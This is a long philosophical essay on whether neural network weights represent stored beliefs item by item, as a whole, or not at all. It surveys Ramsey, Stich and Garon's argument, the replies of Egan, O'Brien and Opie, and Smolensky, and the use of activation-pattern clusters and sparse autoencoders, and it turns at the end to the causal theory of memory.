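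Treating beliefs and desires as patterns in what a person is able and likely to do removes the conflict with shared storage, but it makes ordinary explanation harder. Alice may have gone to the office to see her assistant and not to send e-mail, although she wanted to do both. Her overall skills and habits could be the same whichever reason she acted on. On this view, something else has to explain the difference between the reason she acted on and the one she merely had.

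Stich objected mainly that Clark was guessing what ordinary people think. He found it implausible that they would deny beliefs to his cat, which presumably can't judge that it has misapplied a concept. More generally, he argued that philosophers can't discover the commitments of folk psychology by reflection, just as they can't discover people's often surprising ideas about physics that way. He included his own earlier work in this criticism, which applies equally to the claim that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity and to Clark's denial of that claim.

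### Egan on how beliefs are realized

Egan grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, including the claim that beliefs are inner causes, and argues that distributed networks could satisfy it. (She adds one qualification. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so strictly speaking no one loses just one belief.)

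Egan thinks the argument has a gap where it moves from "no discrete part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition plays no causal role". This follows only if a representation has to be a discrete part to cause anything. Ramsey and colleagues never argue for this, and researchers who work with distributed representations generally assume that such representations do have effects. Egan also thinks that a belief could be discrete at the level of folk psychology without being realized by anything discrete in the network. She compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical structure that realizes it is of no special interest to biochemists. This is a poor example, because biochemists traced the disease in the 1950s to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin. Economics offers a better one,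 since economists can say that a rise in interest rates caused a fall in house prices without supposing that either is a natural unit for physics.

Egan's point is a good objection to the general principle that only discrete parts can be causes, but it does less to explain how one belief can cause an action while another does not. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train on Monday and would have relied on the one about the hotel on Tuesday, something in him must have differed between the two days, even if the difference is too complicated to interest a network theorist. Egan says that the current activation pattern may explain which beliefs are active. That might be right for a large network with many successive states, but someone would have to show which differences in the pattern correspond to relying on the belief about the train, and no one has done this for Network A.

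Egan also partly meets Stich's demand for evidence about ordinary people. Children attribute beliefs and desires competently by the age of six or seven, yet developmental psychologists have found no sign that they hold any view about how inner causes are built. Adults also agree widely about who believes what while disagreeing about what beliefs are made of. Bogdan (2015) likewise denies that common-sense psychology is committed to a definite architecture of the mind, having argued elsewhere that it is a social practice of using and sharing information about other people, not an early scientific theory. But people can rely on an assumption without having considered it. The research Egan cites shows that ordinary people have no theory of mental architecture. It doesn't test what they would say about a mind in which no one could distinguish relying on one belief from relying on another.

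By 1991 Stich had also come to doubt the argument's final step, from the claim that folk psychology is badly wrong about beliefs to the conclusion that there are none. A theory can be wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. In other cases the thing turns out not to exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things. Ramsey and colleagues had treated the choice between these outcomes as a matter of judgement. Stich now suspected that in such cases there is often no fact about whether the old word refers to anything, so "Beliefs do not exist" might be neither true nor false.

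None of this settles how Network A stores its sixteen statements. Egan and Clark may be right that we would still have beliefs whatever we find in the weights, but their arguments make the weights less relevant to that question. Ramsey later turned from beliefs to a more basic question, arguing in a 2007 book that weights like these don't function as representations at all.

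## Whether the weights represent items one by one, only as a whole, or not at all

Ramsey opens his 2007 book, *Representation Reconsidered*, by complaining that cognitive scientists use the word "representation" too freely. In the first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he observes that many of them describe any inner mechanism that produces an ability as encoding the system's knowledge. If the word is used that way, a theory of the mind without representations is almost impossible to imagine. Ramsey compares this with astronomy after Copernicus. Ptolemy's solid spheres had explained why the stars keep their relative positions as they circle the Earth. Once Copernicus had the Earth turning instead, the stars needed nothing to hold them in formation, but he and others kept the spheres.

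Ramsey therefore requires a theory to explain how having a content matters to what a state does, which he calls the job description challenge. In *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009) say Ramsey thinks that classical computer models meet the challenge and connectionist networks do not. In *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, Sprevak (2011) describes the result as partial eliminativism, since Ramsey would keep representations in some psychological theories and remove them from others.

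### Ramsey on telling the items apart

The chapter *Tacit representation and its problems* (Ramsey, 2007) deals with stored weights. It argues against the idea that a system can represent something "tacitly" just by being disposed to behave in the right ways. Part of Ramsey's argument concerns how to tell one stored item from another.

Ramsey had already compared weights with the rules in a classical program in a 1997 paper. O'Brien and Opie (2005) quote it at length in *How do connectionist networks compute?* A program for long addition might have one rule for adding a column and another for carrying a digit. Each rule has its own structure in memory and governs particular steps, so a programmer can say which rule produced which result. In a trained network, some weights may matter more for some answers, but Ramsey argued that no weight encodes a particular command and that "all the system's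 know-how is superimposed on all the weights".

By 2007 Ramsey doubted that the idea of superposed representations was fully intelligible. He asked how the same computational conditions could represent several distinct contents at once. Applied to the small network he built with Stich and Garon, the argument is roughly as follows. If the network has one representation that dogs have fur and another that cats have paws, something must make one state the vehicle of the first content and another the vehicle of the second. But the only lasting states are the weights and biases, and they are the same for both. So the network has at most two dispositions, one to answer yes to each statement. An object can have many dispositions without representing anything, as a rubber band, one of Ramsey's examples, stretches when pulled and melts when heated.

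The two statements share only 20 of the 36 weights that each uses, because their codes switch on different input units. This difference distinguishes the questions, but it can't show that the network has stored the answers separately, because the wiring and the codes alone determine which weights a question uses. The untrained network would use the same 36 weights for "Dogs have fur", although it had learned nothing about dogs.

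A better objection is that one vehicle can carry two contents, as when a line on a map marks both a river and a border. Ramsey could reply that the map's key explains why the line has both contents, and ask what explains it for the weights. The weights do produce different outputs for different inputs, which is the natural answer, but this again describes the network's dispositions, and Ramsey denies that dispositions are enough for representation.

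Also, if nothing in the weights distinguishes one item from another, it follows only that the weights don't contain many representations, and they might still amount to one. To rule that out, Ramsey needs his further claim that the weights as a whole don't function as a representation.

### O'Brien and Opie on weights that resemble a domain

O'Brien and Opie reject that further claim. They define a computation as a causal process whose course depends on the contents of representations. Activation patterns on the hidden units can't determine the course of the step that creates them, because the weights produce those patterns. So if a network computes, the weights must represent something too. O'Brien and Opie agree with Ramsey that nobody had properly explained how.

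Their explanation relies on structural resemblance. One system structurally resembles another if the physical relations among its parts match relations in the other system. In a mercury thermometer, for example, longer columns correspond to higher temperatures, even though length and temperature are different properties.

To look for such a resemblance in weights, O'Brien and Opie used a network that Laakso and Cottrell had designed to sort surfaces by colour. Its 61 input units encode how strongly a surface reflects light at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. Three hidden units connect these to five output units, for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 of these networks to almost 100 per cent accuracy and compared the weights leading to the hidden units in all 190 pairs of networks. The correlations were scattered around an average of zero. Networks that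 did the same job had no obvious likeness in their weights, so it seemed unlikely that each weight matrix had a simple relationship to the colours. (Some of the mismatch may be superficial, because the same three hidden units can appear in six different orders.)

They then examined separately the weights leading into each hidden unit, which they call its fan-in. This time they trained networks on about 25 spectra each for red, green and blue, and plotted each fan-in's 61 weights in order of wavelength. In a typical network, one fan-in was shaped much like the average red spectrum, another like the average green spectrum and the third like the average blue spectrum.

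The likeness affects what the network does. A hidden unit's total input is the dot product of its fan-in with the incoming spectrum, plus a bias, and the dot product tends to be large when the two have similar shapes. With only three wavelengths, from short to long, a red surface's spectrum might be (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) and a blue one's (0.8, 0.3, 0.1). A fan-in matching the red spectrum gives a dot product of 0.86 for red and 0.23 for blue. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the fan-ins represent features of the colour domain and that these contents shape the processing, which is what Ramsey had demanded.

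The evidence is fairly thin. O'Brien and Opie judged the likeness from plots without measuring it numerically, and their example favours their view because the inputs are themselves spectra. Back-propagation changes each weight in a fan-in in proportion to the activation of its input unit, so each training example adds or subtracts a multiple of its own spectrum. It would be surprising if the resulting fan-in never looked like a spectrum. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network has arbitrary codes as inputs, so a fan-in shaped like 11000011 would resemble the code for dogs but not dogs themselves. Any structural resemblance in that network would have to lie in more abstract relations.

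### Many facts on one map

Even if O'Brien and Opie are right about the colour network, its fan-ins do not represent facts one by one, because three fan-ins cannot provide a separate vehicle for each of about 75 training spectra. Each fan-in matches a general feature of the domain, and how the network treats any particular surface depends on all three.

An ordinary map represents many facts without a separate vehicle for each. A map of 100 towns needs 200 coordinates, two for each town, and from these anyone can calculate the 4,950 distances between pairs of towns. The map represents all these distances, though the mapmaker drew no separate mark for any of them.

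The distances between towns do not have separate roles either. Moving one town changes up to 99 distances, and with so many towns no small adjustment can change just one. A network's weights may allow more independent changes. In Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network, someone editing the weights could probably change one of the sixteen answers slightly while holding the other fifteen fixed. So even when the whole set of weights is the representation, whether its contents have separate vehicles is a different question from whether they have separate roles.

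The map comparison weakens Ramsey's conclusion that the weights don't represent at all, because elsewhere he accepts structural resemblance as a basis for representation. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez describe his example of two cars on a curving, walled track. The first has rods on its bumper that turn the steering when they touch a wall, and the second has a rudder that runs in a groove shaped like the track. Ramsey thinks the rods are only switches but the groove stands in for the track, even though neither car has a mind.

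Fan-ins seem to fall between the rods and the groove. They work because they match something, as the groove does, but each makes a unit respond to a certain kind of input, as the rods do. A lock also works because its pins match the shape of the key, but few people would say that it represents the key. To treat fan-ins as more than locks, O'Brien and Opie need the relations among them to matter as well as the fit of each one. They do point out that the three fan-ins together produce a map of the colours in the hidden units' activations.

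On the narrower point about items, their account agrees with Ramsey. It gives the weights a content but offers no way to identify which part or aspect of them represents one fact rather than another.

### Does dividing the weights into fan-ins help?

Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez think Ramsey's worry about several contents sharing exactly the same conditions arises only if the vehicle is the whole weight matrix. If the vehicles are fan-ins, the conditions differ, since each fan-in is a different row of the matrix.

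Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network has four hidden units, and so four fan-ins, but it learned sixteen statements. At least one fan-in would have to carry several statements, and in fact every fan-in contributes to every answer. Dividing the matrix into rows therefore produces separate vehicles for something, perhaps for general features of the animals, but not for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws". Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez themselves say that fan-ins "do not superpose in Ramsey's sense", so their reply leaves his question about superposed items unanswered.

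Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez are more persuasive in their larger aim of undermining Ramsey's division between classical models that represent and connectionist models that don't. One of Ramsey's clear cases of representation is a family diagram, with names joined by arrows for relations such as "married to", which someone can use to work out relationships that nobody had noted before. A network that Hinton trained on family relationships in 1986 could also infer links that weren't in its training. They argue that if the diagram represents the family because its pattern of links matches the family's, then a network whose internal states stand in matching relations represents the family too.

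They also argue that a matching structure isn't enough even in the classical case. If someone cuts a map into squares and puts them back in the wrong order, a secret agent who has memorized the right order can still navigate by it, while anyone else would get lost. They conclude that a map represents a place only for somebody who knows how to use it, and that the same is true of an uncut map, since people learn to read maps from other people. But Ramsey wanted an explanation that did not presuppose a thinking user. If there is no such explanation, classical models fail his challenge too.

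The linear associator has a counterpart to the scrambled map. Its matrix can be written as a sum of associations in infinitely many ways, and only someone who has the keys knows which sum the trainer intended. But the associator returns the right value without such a person, because the keys arrive as inputs. Ramsey could similarly say that the second car follows its groove whether or not anyone can read the groove as a map. Only dividing the matrix into the intended items requires an interpreter, and that supports his doubts about items more than a general doubt about representation.

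### Smolensky's regions of weight space

In *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995), Paul Smolensky agreed that no part of Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network holds a single belief, but argued that separate beliefs could be properties of the whole list of weights, considered as a point in weight space. He distinguished two kinds, C-beliefs and L-beliefs.

The geometry is simplest for a network without hidden units that answers yes when its total input is above zero. A network with n weights corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space. It answers yes to a statement if

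weights · code of the statement > 0.

The points that satisfy this condition fill half of the space, on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the code. A network has the C-belief that the statement is true if its weights lie in that half. For a false statement, the weights should lie on the other side. The network answers every trained statement correctly if its weights lie in the overlap of all these halves, which Smolensky calls the solution space.

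With two weights we can follow this by hand. Let the code for "Dogs have fur" be (1, 0) and the code for "Cats have paws" be (0.6, 0.8). The first C-belief requires only that the first weight be positive. The second requires that 0.6 times the first weight plus 0.8 times the second be positive. Weights of (1, 0.5) meet both conditions, with a total of 1 for each statement. Of the 360 degrees of directions in which the weights could point, 180 satisfy the first condition and about 127 satisfy both. (Gardner's calculation of capacity measures how fast this overlap shrinks as a network has to store more.)

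Suppose a disturbance then changes the weights to (1, −1). The total for dogs is still 1, but the total for cats is −0.2, so the network has lost one C-belief and kept the other. Smolensky describes Network B in the same way. It learned "Fish have eggs" in addition to the original sixteen statements, so its weights lie in a solution space for seventeen statements, which is smaller than the space for sixteen. If a disturbance moved the weights out of the smaller space but not the larger one, it would make sense to say that the network had forgotten the seventeenth belief and kept the rest.

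Smolensky can also use C-beliefs to answer the claim that networks with the same belief have nothing projectable in common. If two networks with the same layout and codes both hold that dogs have fur, their weights lie in the same region, however different the individual numbers are. Sharing a region involves more than both answering yes. For instance, the distance from a network's weights to the region's boundary is the smallest change that could make the network lose the belief. In the example, this distance is 1 for both beliefs.

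However, a C-belief is not a part of the weights. The weights are like the position of a ship in the Channel that is within 50 kilometres of both Dover and Calais. If the ship sails west, it can end up more than 50 kilometres from Calais while still within 50 kilometres of Dover, even though its position was never made up of a Dover part and a Calais part.

### Difficulties with C-beliefs

Flat boundaries can't describe the network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon actually trained. That network needs its hidden units to classify all sixteen statements correctly, so without them no weight setting would lie in all sixteen halves. With hidden units, each statement has a region of weight settings, but the region's boundary is curved and may have no simple description. Saying that the weights lie in that region is then close to saying that the network outputs yes, which is the disposition that Ramsey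 had already refused to count as a representation.

A network can also acquire a C-belief in a statement without being trained on it. In the two-weight network, suppose a third statement has the code (1.6, 0.8), the sum of the other two codes. Any weights that give positive totals for the first two statements also give a positive total for the third, so the network has a C-belief in it too. This could be a virtue, because people who believe two things often believe some of their consequences. But it means that a list of C-beliefs isn't a list of what the network stored, and that the network can't lose the third C-belief without losing at least one of the others.

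The most serious difficulty is that propositional modularity requires beliefs to be distinct causes, and C-beliefs are not. The network's answer to a new statement depends on the exact position of its weights in weight space, and every weight may contribute. The fact that this position lies inside the region for "Cats have paws" makes no separate contribution. Smolensky accepted that C-beliefs are not discrete at the level that describes the steps of processing. He claimed only that connectionist theory "partly" redeems the classical notion of belief, since C-beliefs have contents and can be gained or lost separately.

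### L-beliefs and the rest of the training set

An L-belief is more like a component of the network's weights. It is a single list of weights that encodes one statement and is at right angles to the codes of all the other statements in the training set. In the two-weight example, the L-beliefs can be (1, −0.75) for "Dogs have fur" and (0, 1.25) for "Cats have paws", the same vectors that separated the two facts in the corrected linear associator. They add up to (1, 0.5), the weights of the network.

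Subtracting the cat vector therefore leaves the dog answer unchanged. But an L-belief depends on the rest of the list. If the network is given a third weight, the two codes become (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). If it then learns another true statement with the code (0.6, 0, 0.8), the L-belief about dogs changes from (1, −0.75, 0) to (1, −0.75, −0.75), even though the network has learned nothing new about dogs and gives the same answer about their fur. It is doubtful that a state is functionally discrete if adding an unrelated belief changes it.

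Neither kind of belief has every property that Smolensky might want. The region for a C-belief depends only on the statement's code, but it doesn't identify any component of the weights. An L-belief is a component, but identifying it requires the full list of training statements. If there are more statements than weights, the codes can't all be independent, so some statements have no L-belief.

### Stich and Warfield's reply

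Stich and Warfield replied to Smolensky and Clark in *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* (1995). They took Smolensky to have conceded that beliefs in such networks lack propositional modularity. They agreed with him that this doesn't show that beliefs don't exist, but their reason didn't involve regions of weight space. Like Stich in 1991, they thought the claim that folk psychology is seriously wrong doesn't by itself establish that there are no beliefs, and they examined two ways to get from the first claim to the second.

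One way to argue that beliefs don't exist if nothing in the mind has propositional modularity is to assume that a word such as "belief" refers to whatever fits the descriptions people associate with it. If the descriptions are badly wrong, the word refers to nothing. Stich and Warfield answered with the rival theory of Kripke and Putnam, in which a word's reference depends on a causal history that leads back to its first use. On that theory, ancient people who took the stars to be holes in the dome of the sky were still talking about the stars. The other way is to say that propositional modularity is part of what it means to be a belief. Stich and Warfield found it rather arbitrary to decide which properties are essential, and noted that the idea relies on a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact that many philosophers think Quine discredited.

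If they are right, Smolensky doesn't need C-beliefs to defend belief against Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument. But their reply doesn't help settle whether the weights represent items one by one, only as a whole, or not at all.

### What each position allows

Ramsey denies that the items stored in a network's weights are separate in any of the three senses. No weight or group of weights is dedicated to one item, and he wouldn't accept L-beliefs as separate components if only someone with the training list can find them. He also denies that one item can have a role of its own, since he sees only dispositions of the whole network.

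O'Brien and Opie allow separate parts, but only for general features of a domain, such as the typical spectrum of a red surface. Their account assigns no part, component or role to an individual fact, though it doesn't rule out separate components or roles.

Smolensky gives up the claim that beliefs are separate parts of the network, but keeps some other features of separate representations. L-beliefs are separate components relative to a particular training set. C-beliefs meet one of the two requirements for separate roles, because a network can often lose one and keep the others. They don't meet the second requirement, illustrated by the Inspector Clouseau case, because Smolensky's geometry doesn't distinguish a belief that the network used from one that it merely had.

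## Telling contents apart by clusters of activation patterns

Ramsey, Stich and Garon refused to identify a lasting belief with an activation pattern, which disappears when the next input arrives. But activation patterns are much easier to tell apart than anything in the weights, and since the 1980s researchers have studied trained networks by sorting their activation patterns into groups. Some philosophers think these groups are the network's representations.

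### How cluster analysis works

To do a cluster analysis, a researcher stops training, presents each input in turn and records the pattern of activation across the hidden units. The researcher then measures the distance between each pair of patterns, joins the closest two, and keeps joining the nearest patterns or groups until only one group is left.

Suppose a network with two hidden units responds to the letter b with the pattern (0.1, 0.2), to p with (0.2, 0.2), to a with (0.8, 0.9), to e with (0.9, 0.7) and to o with (0.4, 0.9). The patterns for b and p are the closest, 0.10 apart, so they form the first pair. The patterns for a and e, 0.22 apart, form the second. The pattern for o is 0.40 from its nearest neighbour, a, so it joins a and e. That leaves two groups, whose nearest members, p and o, are 0.73 apart. A tree of these groupings has the consonants on one branch and the vowels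 on the other.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg used cluster analysis in 1987 on NETtalk, a network they had trained to turn English spelling into speech sounds. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) report in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the resulting tree placed the hard "c" sound with "k", and that its highest division separated vowels from consonants. In Elman's word-predicting network, every occurrence of a word has its own activation pattern. Shea (2003) reports in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that cluster analysis divided these patterns into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate ones, although the input codes gave no information about grammar or meaning.

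### Content as position among other patterns

The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of meaning, called state-space semantics, on such findings. Each hidden unit supplies one dimension of a space, and each activation pattern is a point in it. In Churchland's early examples, each dimension stood for a property, and a point's content depended on its position along each dimension. By 1998 he held that content depends on a point's position relative to the other points that have content, and on its causal links to the outside world.

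One of his examples was a network that Cottrell and a colleague had trained on photographs of 11 people and some scenes without faces. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes how its hidden patterns divided into a region for faces and a region for everything else. The face region divided into male and female parts, and these into smaller regions for individual people. Churchland took the average of each part as its prototype, and points midway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to faces of ambiguous gender. The network identified the 11 people in new photographs 98 per cent of the time. (It had output units for gender, so the division between male and female was partly a product of what it had been trained to report.)

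Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in a 1992 book that this theory could not explain how two people, or two networks, share a content. Similar positions in the same space might give two states similar contents, but two networks with different units have different spaces. To say the spaces are the same, one would first have to show that their dimensions mean the same thing, but sameness of meaning was what the theory was supposed to explain.

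Laakso and Cottrell instead compared the distances between activation patterns within each network and ignored the dimensions. Suppose one network places its patterns for red and purple 0.2 apart, those for purple and green 0.7 apart, and those for red and green 0.8 apart. In another network, with more hidden units, the same distances are 0.3, 1.05 and 1.2. Each is one and a half times the corresponding distance in the first network, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1. The networks don't need the same number of units, and rotating or uniformly enlarging a network's whole arrangement of patterns doesn't change the correlation.

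Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, but the researchers encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three of the codes represented the light each sample reflected. The fourth gave only the sample's number in the list, which carried some information because the list was in order of colour. They trained five networks on each code, starting from different random weights. The distances between activation patterns always correlated above 0.87 across networks with the same code, and they correlated above 0.8 across networks with different codes for the reflected light.

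A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each of the two codes tested. The correlation between the hidden patterns and the inputs was only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs. Laakso and Cottrell published a longer version in 2000, and Townsend repeated its experiments and obtained similar results.

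This answers the objection about different numbers of units, but the evidence about different senses is weaker. Two of the three codes for reflected light were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. In the second experiment, the correlation was about 0.3 between networks that received the reflected light and networks that received only list numbers. Laakso and Cottrell suspected that these networks had too little training.

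In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore argue that explanations of behaviour need sameness of content, not just similarity. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false of a comatose Nixon. A landscape with a tiger in it can look much like one without, and noticing the difference is part of what minds are for. Similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. Shea accepts that similarity of content makes no sense unless sameness of content is possible, but thinks that two networks can have the same content if they group the same things together.

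### Same groups, different arrangement

Two networks can produce highly correlated distances even if they differ in which people's photographs they place near each other. Their distances will agree considerably as long as both networks place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart.

Townsend tested for this by training networks to name the people in two collections of photographs, one of ten people and one of fifteen. He compared the distances between all the patterns, as Laakso and Cottrell had done, and then the distances between the average patterns for each person.

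| Average correlation between networks | Ten people | Fifteen people |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hidden units, all patterns | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 80 hidden units, average patterns | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 hidden units, all patterns | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 25 hidden units, average patterns | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks grouped the photographs in similar ways, but there was almost no agreement between them in which people they represented as alike. Even so, every group of networks Townsend trained was at least 91 per cent accurate on photographs withheld from training. If a person's pattern gets its content from its position among the others, as Churchland held, these small networks represented the same people with quite different contents. It seems simpler to say that they represented the same people but arranged the patterns differently. Shea's theory allows this, because it uses the distances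 between patterns to find the clusters but doesn't make a cluster's position part of its content.

Townsend himself favours theories on which the arrangement matters. His colour networks developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour. He also describes work by Raizada and Connolly on brain scans of six people who had each seen eight kinds of stimulus. For each person, they tried every way of assigning the eight labels to the eight patterns of brain activity, and kept the one that made the similarities between labelled patterns best match the average for the other people. This labelled 44 of the 48 patterns correctly. So in some systems the arrangement is regular enough to identify what each pattern is about, even if a network can represent its categories without that arrangement.

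Comparing average patterns also helps with Calvo Garzón's objection that Laakso and Cottrell's method works only for networks that have received identical inputs. Two people can both learn what dogs are without seeing the same dog. Townsend points out that one can compare averages for the same category even if the networks have no examples in common.

Two systems can arrange their activation patterns in the same way but work by different mechanisms. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how researchers who compare these arrangements in brains and artificial networks could draw mistaken conclusions about how the systems work, and how this could produce the contradictory findings in that field.

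### Clusters as vehicles

Most researchers who use cluster analysis treat it as a description of what a network does. Shea makes the stronger claim that the clusters are the vehicles of content in the hidden layer.

Shea was trying to replace the common assumption that each hidden unit stands for a property of its own. A single unit usually responds to a mixed set of inputs, so the assumption leads to long, disjunctive contents that nobody would use to explain behaviour. It also implies that networks with different units have different contents. If all the activation patterns in a cluster count as one vehicle, however, two networks can have the same vehicles despite having different weights and different numbers of units. Shea compares this grouping with the way a digital computer might count any voltage below 1.4 volts as 0 and any higher voltage as 1.

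Shea's argument for giving clusters content depends on how networks deal with new inputs. The network has never received a new input's code, so a stored answer to that code can't explain a correct response. But the new input often produces a hidden pattern inside an existing cluster, and the network then treats it like the training examples in that cluster. This would work only by luck unless the new input shared a task-relevant property with those examples. Shea concludes that the cluster represents whatever relevant property is common to the inputs in that cluster and distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters.

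On Shea's account, a cluster can misrepresent. If a consonant in an unfamiliar word produced a pattern in NETtalk's vowel cluster, the hidden layer would be representing the consonant as a vowel, and NETtalk would probably mispronounce it. Shea's account gives a reason to call this an error in the hidden layer, while using clusters merely to describe activation patterns does not. However, the account presupposes what the outputs represent, which in a trained network depends on the trainer's intentions.

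Clusters might also answer Ramsey, Stich and Garon's claim that networks which store the same information have nothing projectable in common. O'Brien and Opie found no correlation on average between the weights of networks trained on a colour task much like Laakso and Cottrell's. But the distances between hidden activation patterns were highly correlated across Laakso and Cottrell's networks. Similar clusters could be the common feature that explains why such networks sort new colours in the same way.

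Shea also needs nearness to affect the network's processing, not only the researcher's analysis. He argues, correctly, that nearby patterns give the next layer similar inputs whatever the weights are, but the next layer may still respond to them differently. Suppose an output unit has weights of 20 and −20 from two hidden units and switches on when its total input is above zero. The patterns (0.50, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.50) are only 0.07 apart, yet the first gives a total of 1 and the second −1. The patterns (0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0.8) are more than 1 apart, and both give a total of 2. In this network, plain distance is a poor guide to whether two patterns have the same effect.

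### How many clusters are there?

A tree of clusters doesn't determine how many clusters there are. In the example with five letters, a researcher who joins only patterns less than 0.15 apart gets four clusters: b with p, and each vowel alone. A limit of 0.3 gives three clusters, and a limit of 0.5 gives two. One could choose two because the gap between the last two joins is the largest, but this is only a rule of thumb.

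Shea acknowledges that clusters can have vague boundaries and that there are several ways to find them. He allows for clusters at more than one level where differences within a cluster affect later processing. NETtalk would then have one vehicle for consonants in general and others for particular kinds of consonant. This is reasonable, since "animal" and "dog" are both useful categories, but it means the number of vehicles depends on the level at which one counts them.

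Clusters also depend on the scale of each unit's activation. Suppose the two hidden units in the letter example use a common activation function that returns the total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the first unit's bias and incoming weights by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the pattern for o is now (4, 0.9), which is 2.1 from p, at (2, 0.2), and 4 from a, at (8, 0.9), so cluster analysis would put o with the consonants. The two networks would have different clusters even though they always give the same answers, by steps that differ only in scale.

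Townsend describes a proposal by Azhar that avoids both choices by drawing the boundaries where the network's output changes. All the hidden patterns that lead to the same classification form one region, and the region's content is the class of input most strongly associated with it. Rescaling a unit moves the boundaries along with the patterns, so each input stays in the same region. But regions defined by the final classification can miss the intermediate groupings that made the clusters interesting, such as NETtalk's vowels and consonants.

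Many researchers who study language models now use sparse autoencoders instead of sorting whole patterns into groups. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation pattern as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a long list, so one pattern can have several features at once. The list depends on how researchers produce it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. An older type of autoencoder was more stable. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders picked out features that smaller ones missed, and that many features could be broken down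 further. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

These results make it hard to infer the number of contents from the number of features that one autoencoder finds. They don't show that the features are arbitrary, though, because each autoencoder may find a different selection from a larger set that the model uses.

### From momentary patterns to stored items

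Even a perfect method of sorting activation patterns would not show how the weights store what the network has learned. According to Shea, a cluster represents something about the current input, roughly "this one is a vowel". But a network also has to keep standing information, such as the fact that dogs have fur, while it is processing something else.

Block and Jackson's idea of treating a belief as a disposition would identify a stored item by the pattern it would produce. But in Network A, the first of Ramsey, Stich and Garon's two networks, every statement the coding allows produces some hidden pattern, including false statements and ones that weren't in the training set. Even an untrained network with random weights would produce one for "Dogs have fur". So the fact that a statement produces a pattern is no evidence that the network has stored that statement.

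Shea counts only inputs that the trained network classifies correctly, so clusters exclude some of these cases. But they may be too coarse to separate the statements. If "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" produced patterns in the same cluster, that cluster could represent something about furry mammals, but it could not be the vehicle of either statement alone.

The hidden patterns also leave out part of what Network A stores. Reversing the signs of its output unit's bias and four incoming weights would turn an output of 0.95 into 0.05, and the network would then classify every true statement as false and vice versa. Its hidden patterns, and therefore its clusters, would not change.

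Clusters of activation patterns also cannot show whether stored items share weights. In the simplified version of Hintzman's memory model, separate traces and a single combined matrix return the same patterns, so cluster analysis would give identical trees for both. One would have to compare the weights directly, but Townsend notes that there is no generally accepted way to compare what different sets of weights represent. *Form and Content in Mental Representation* (Simms, 2004) therefore treats O'Brien and Opie's view as a separate theory, which Simms calls "weight state semantics".

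Clusters are more useful for telling which stored item a network is using. If a network reached Inspector Clouseau's conclusion about the butler over many steps, its patterns might pass through a cluster associated with the closed hotel on one occasion and a cluster associated with the cancelled train on another. Egan thought this kind of difference in activity could explain which beliefs are active, even if both items were stored in the same weights. Network A can't provide an example because it passes through only one hidden pattern on the way to each answer. In a larger network, a researcher would also have to change the pattern and see whether the conclusion changed, since a cluster can be active without affecting the answer.

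## Telling stored items apart by the events that caused them

Two memories might share every weight and still have been caused by different events. Philosophers have argued about this way of distinguishing memories since 1966, when C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published *Remembering*. Their theory concerns memory for events a person has experienced, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* distinguishes from memory for facts, such as that Descartes died in Sweden.

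### The causal theory of memory

Martin and Deutscher held that remembering an event requires having experienced it, representing it accurately, and having that experience cause the representation in the right way. Langland-Hassan (2022), in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, retells one of their examples. Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, so Gray tells him about it in detail. Kent later forgets this conversation and believes he remembers the first accident. His experience caused his present representation of the accident, but only through Gray's account, so he has relearned what happened rather than remembered it.

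To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher required the experience to leave a lasting state in the person, the memory trace, that later helps produce the representation. They didn't rely on how remembering feels, because people can be wrong about whether they are remembering. In another of their examples, a painter thinks he has invented a scene but is remembering it from childhood.

A state can have the right origin without being a memory. *Representing the past* (Robins, 2016) describes a woman who becomes suggestible when someone hypnotizes her at a birthday party. Whenever her suggestibility is active, she accepts whatever anyone tells her. If someone then describes the party, she will represent it accurately because of a state she acquired there, but she won't be remembering it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the event. Robins thinks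 it is enough for the trace to represent the event. On her reading, the theory identifies a memory trace by its content, which excludes the hypnosis case, and by its origin, which excludes relearning.

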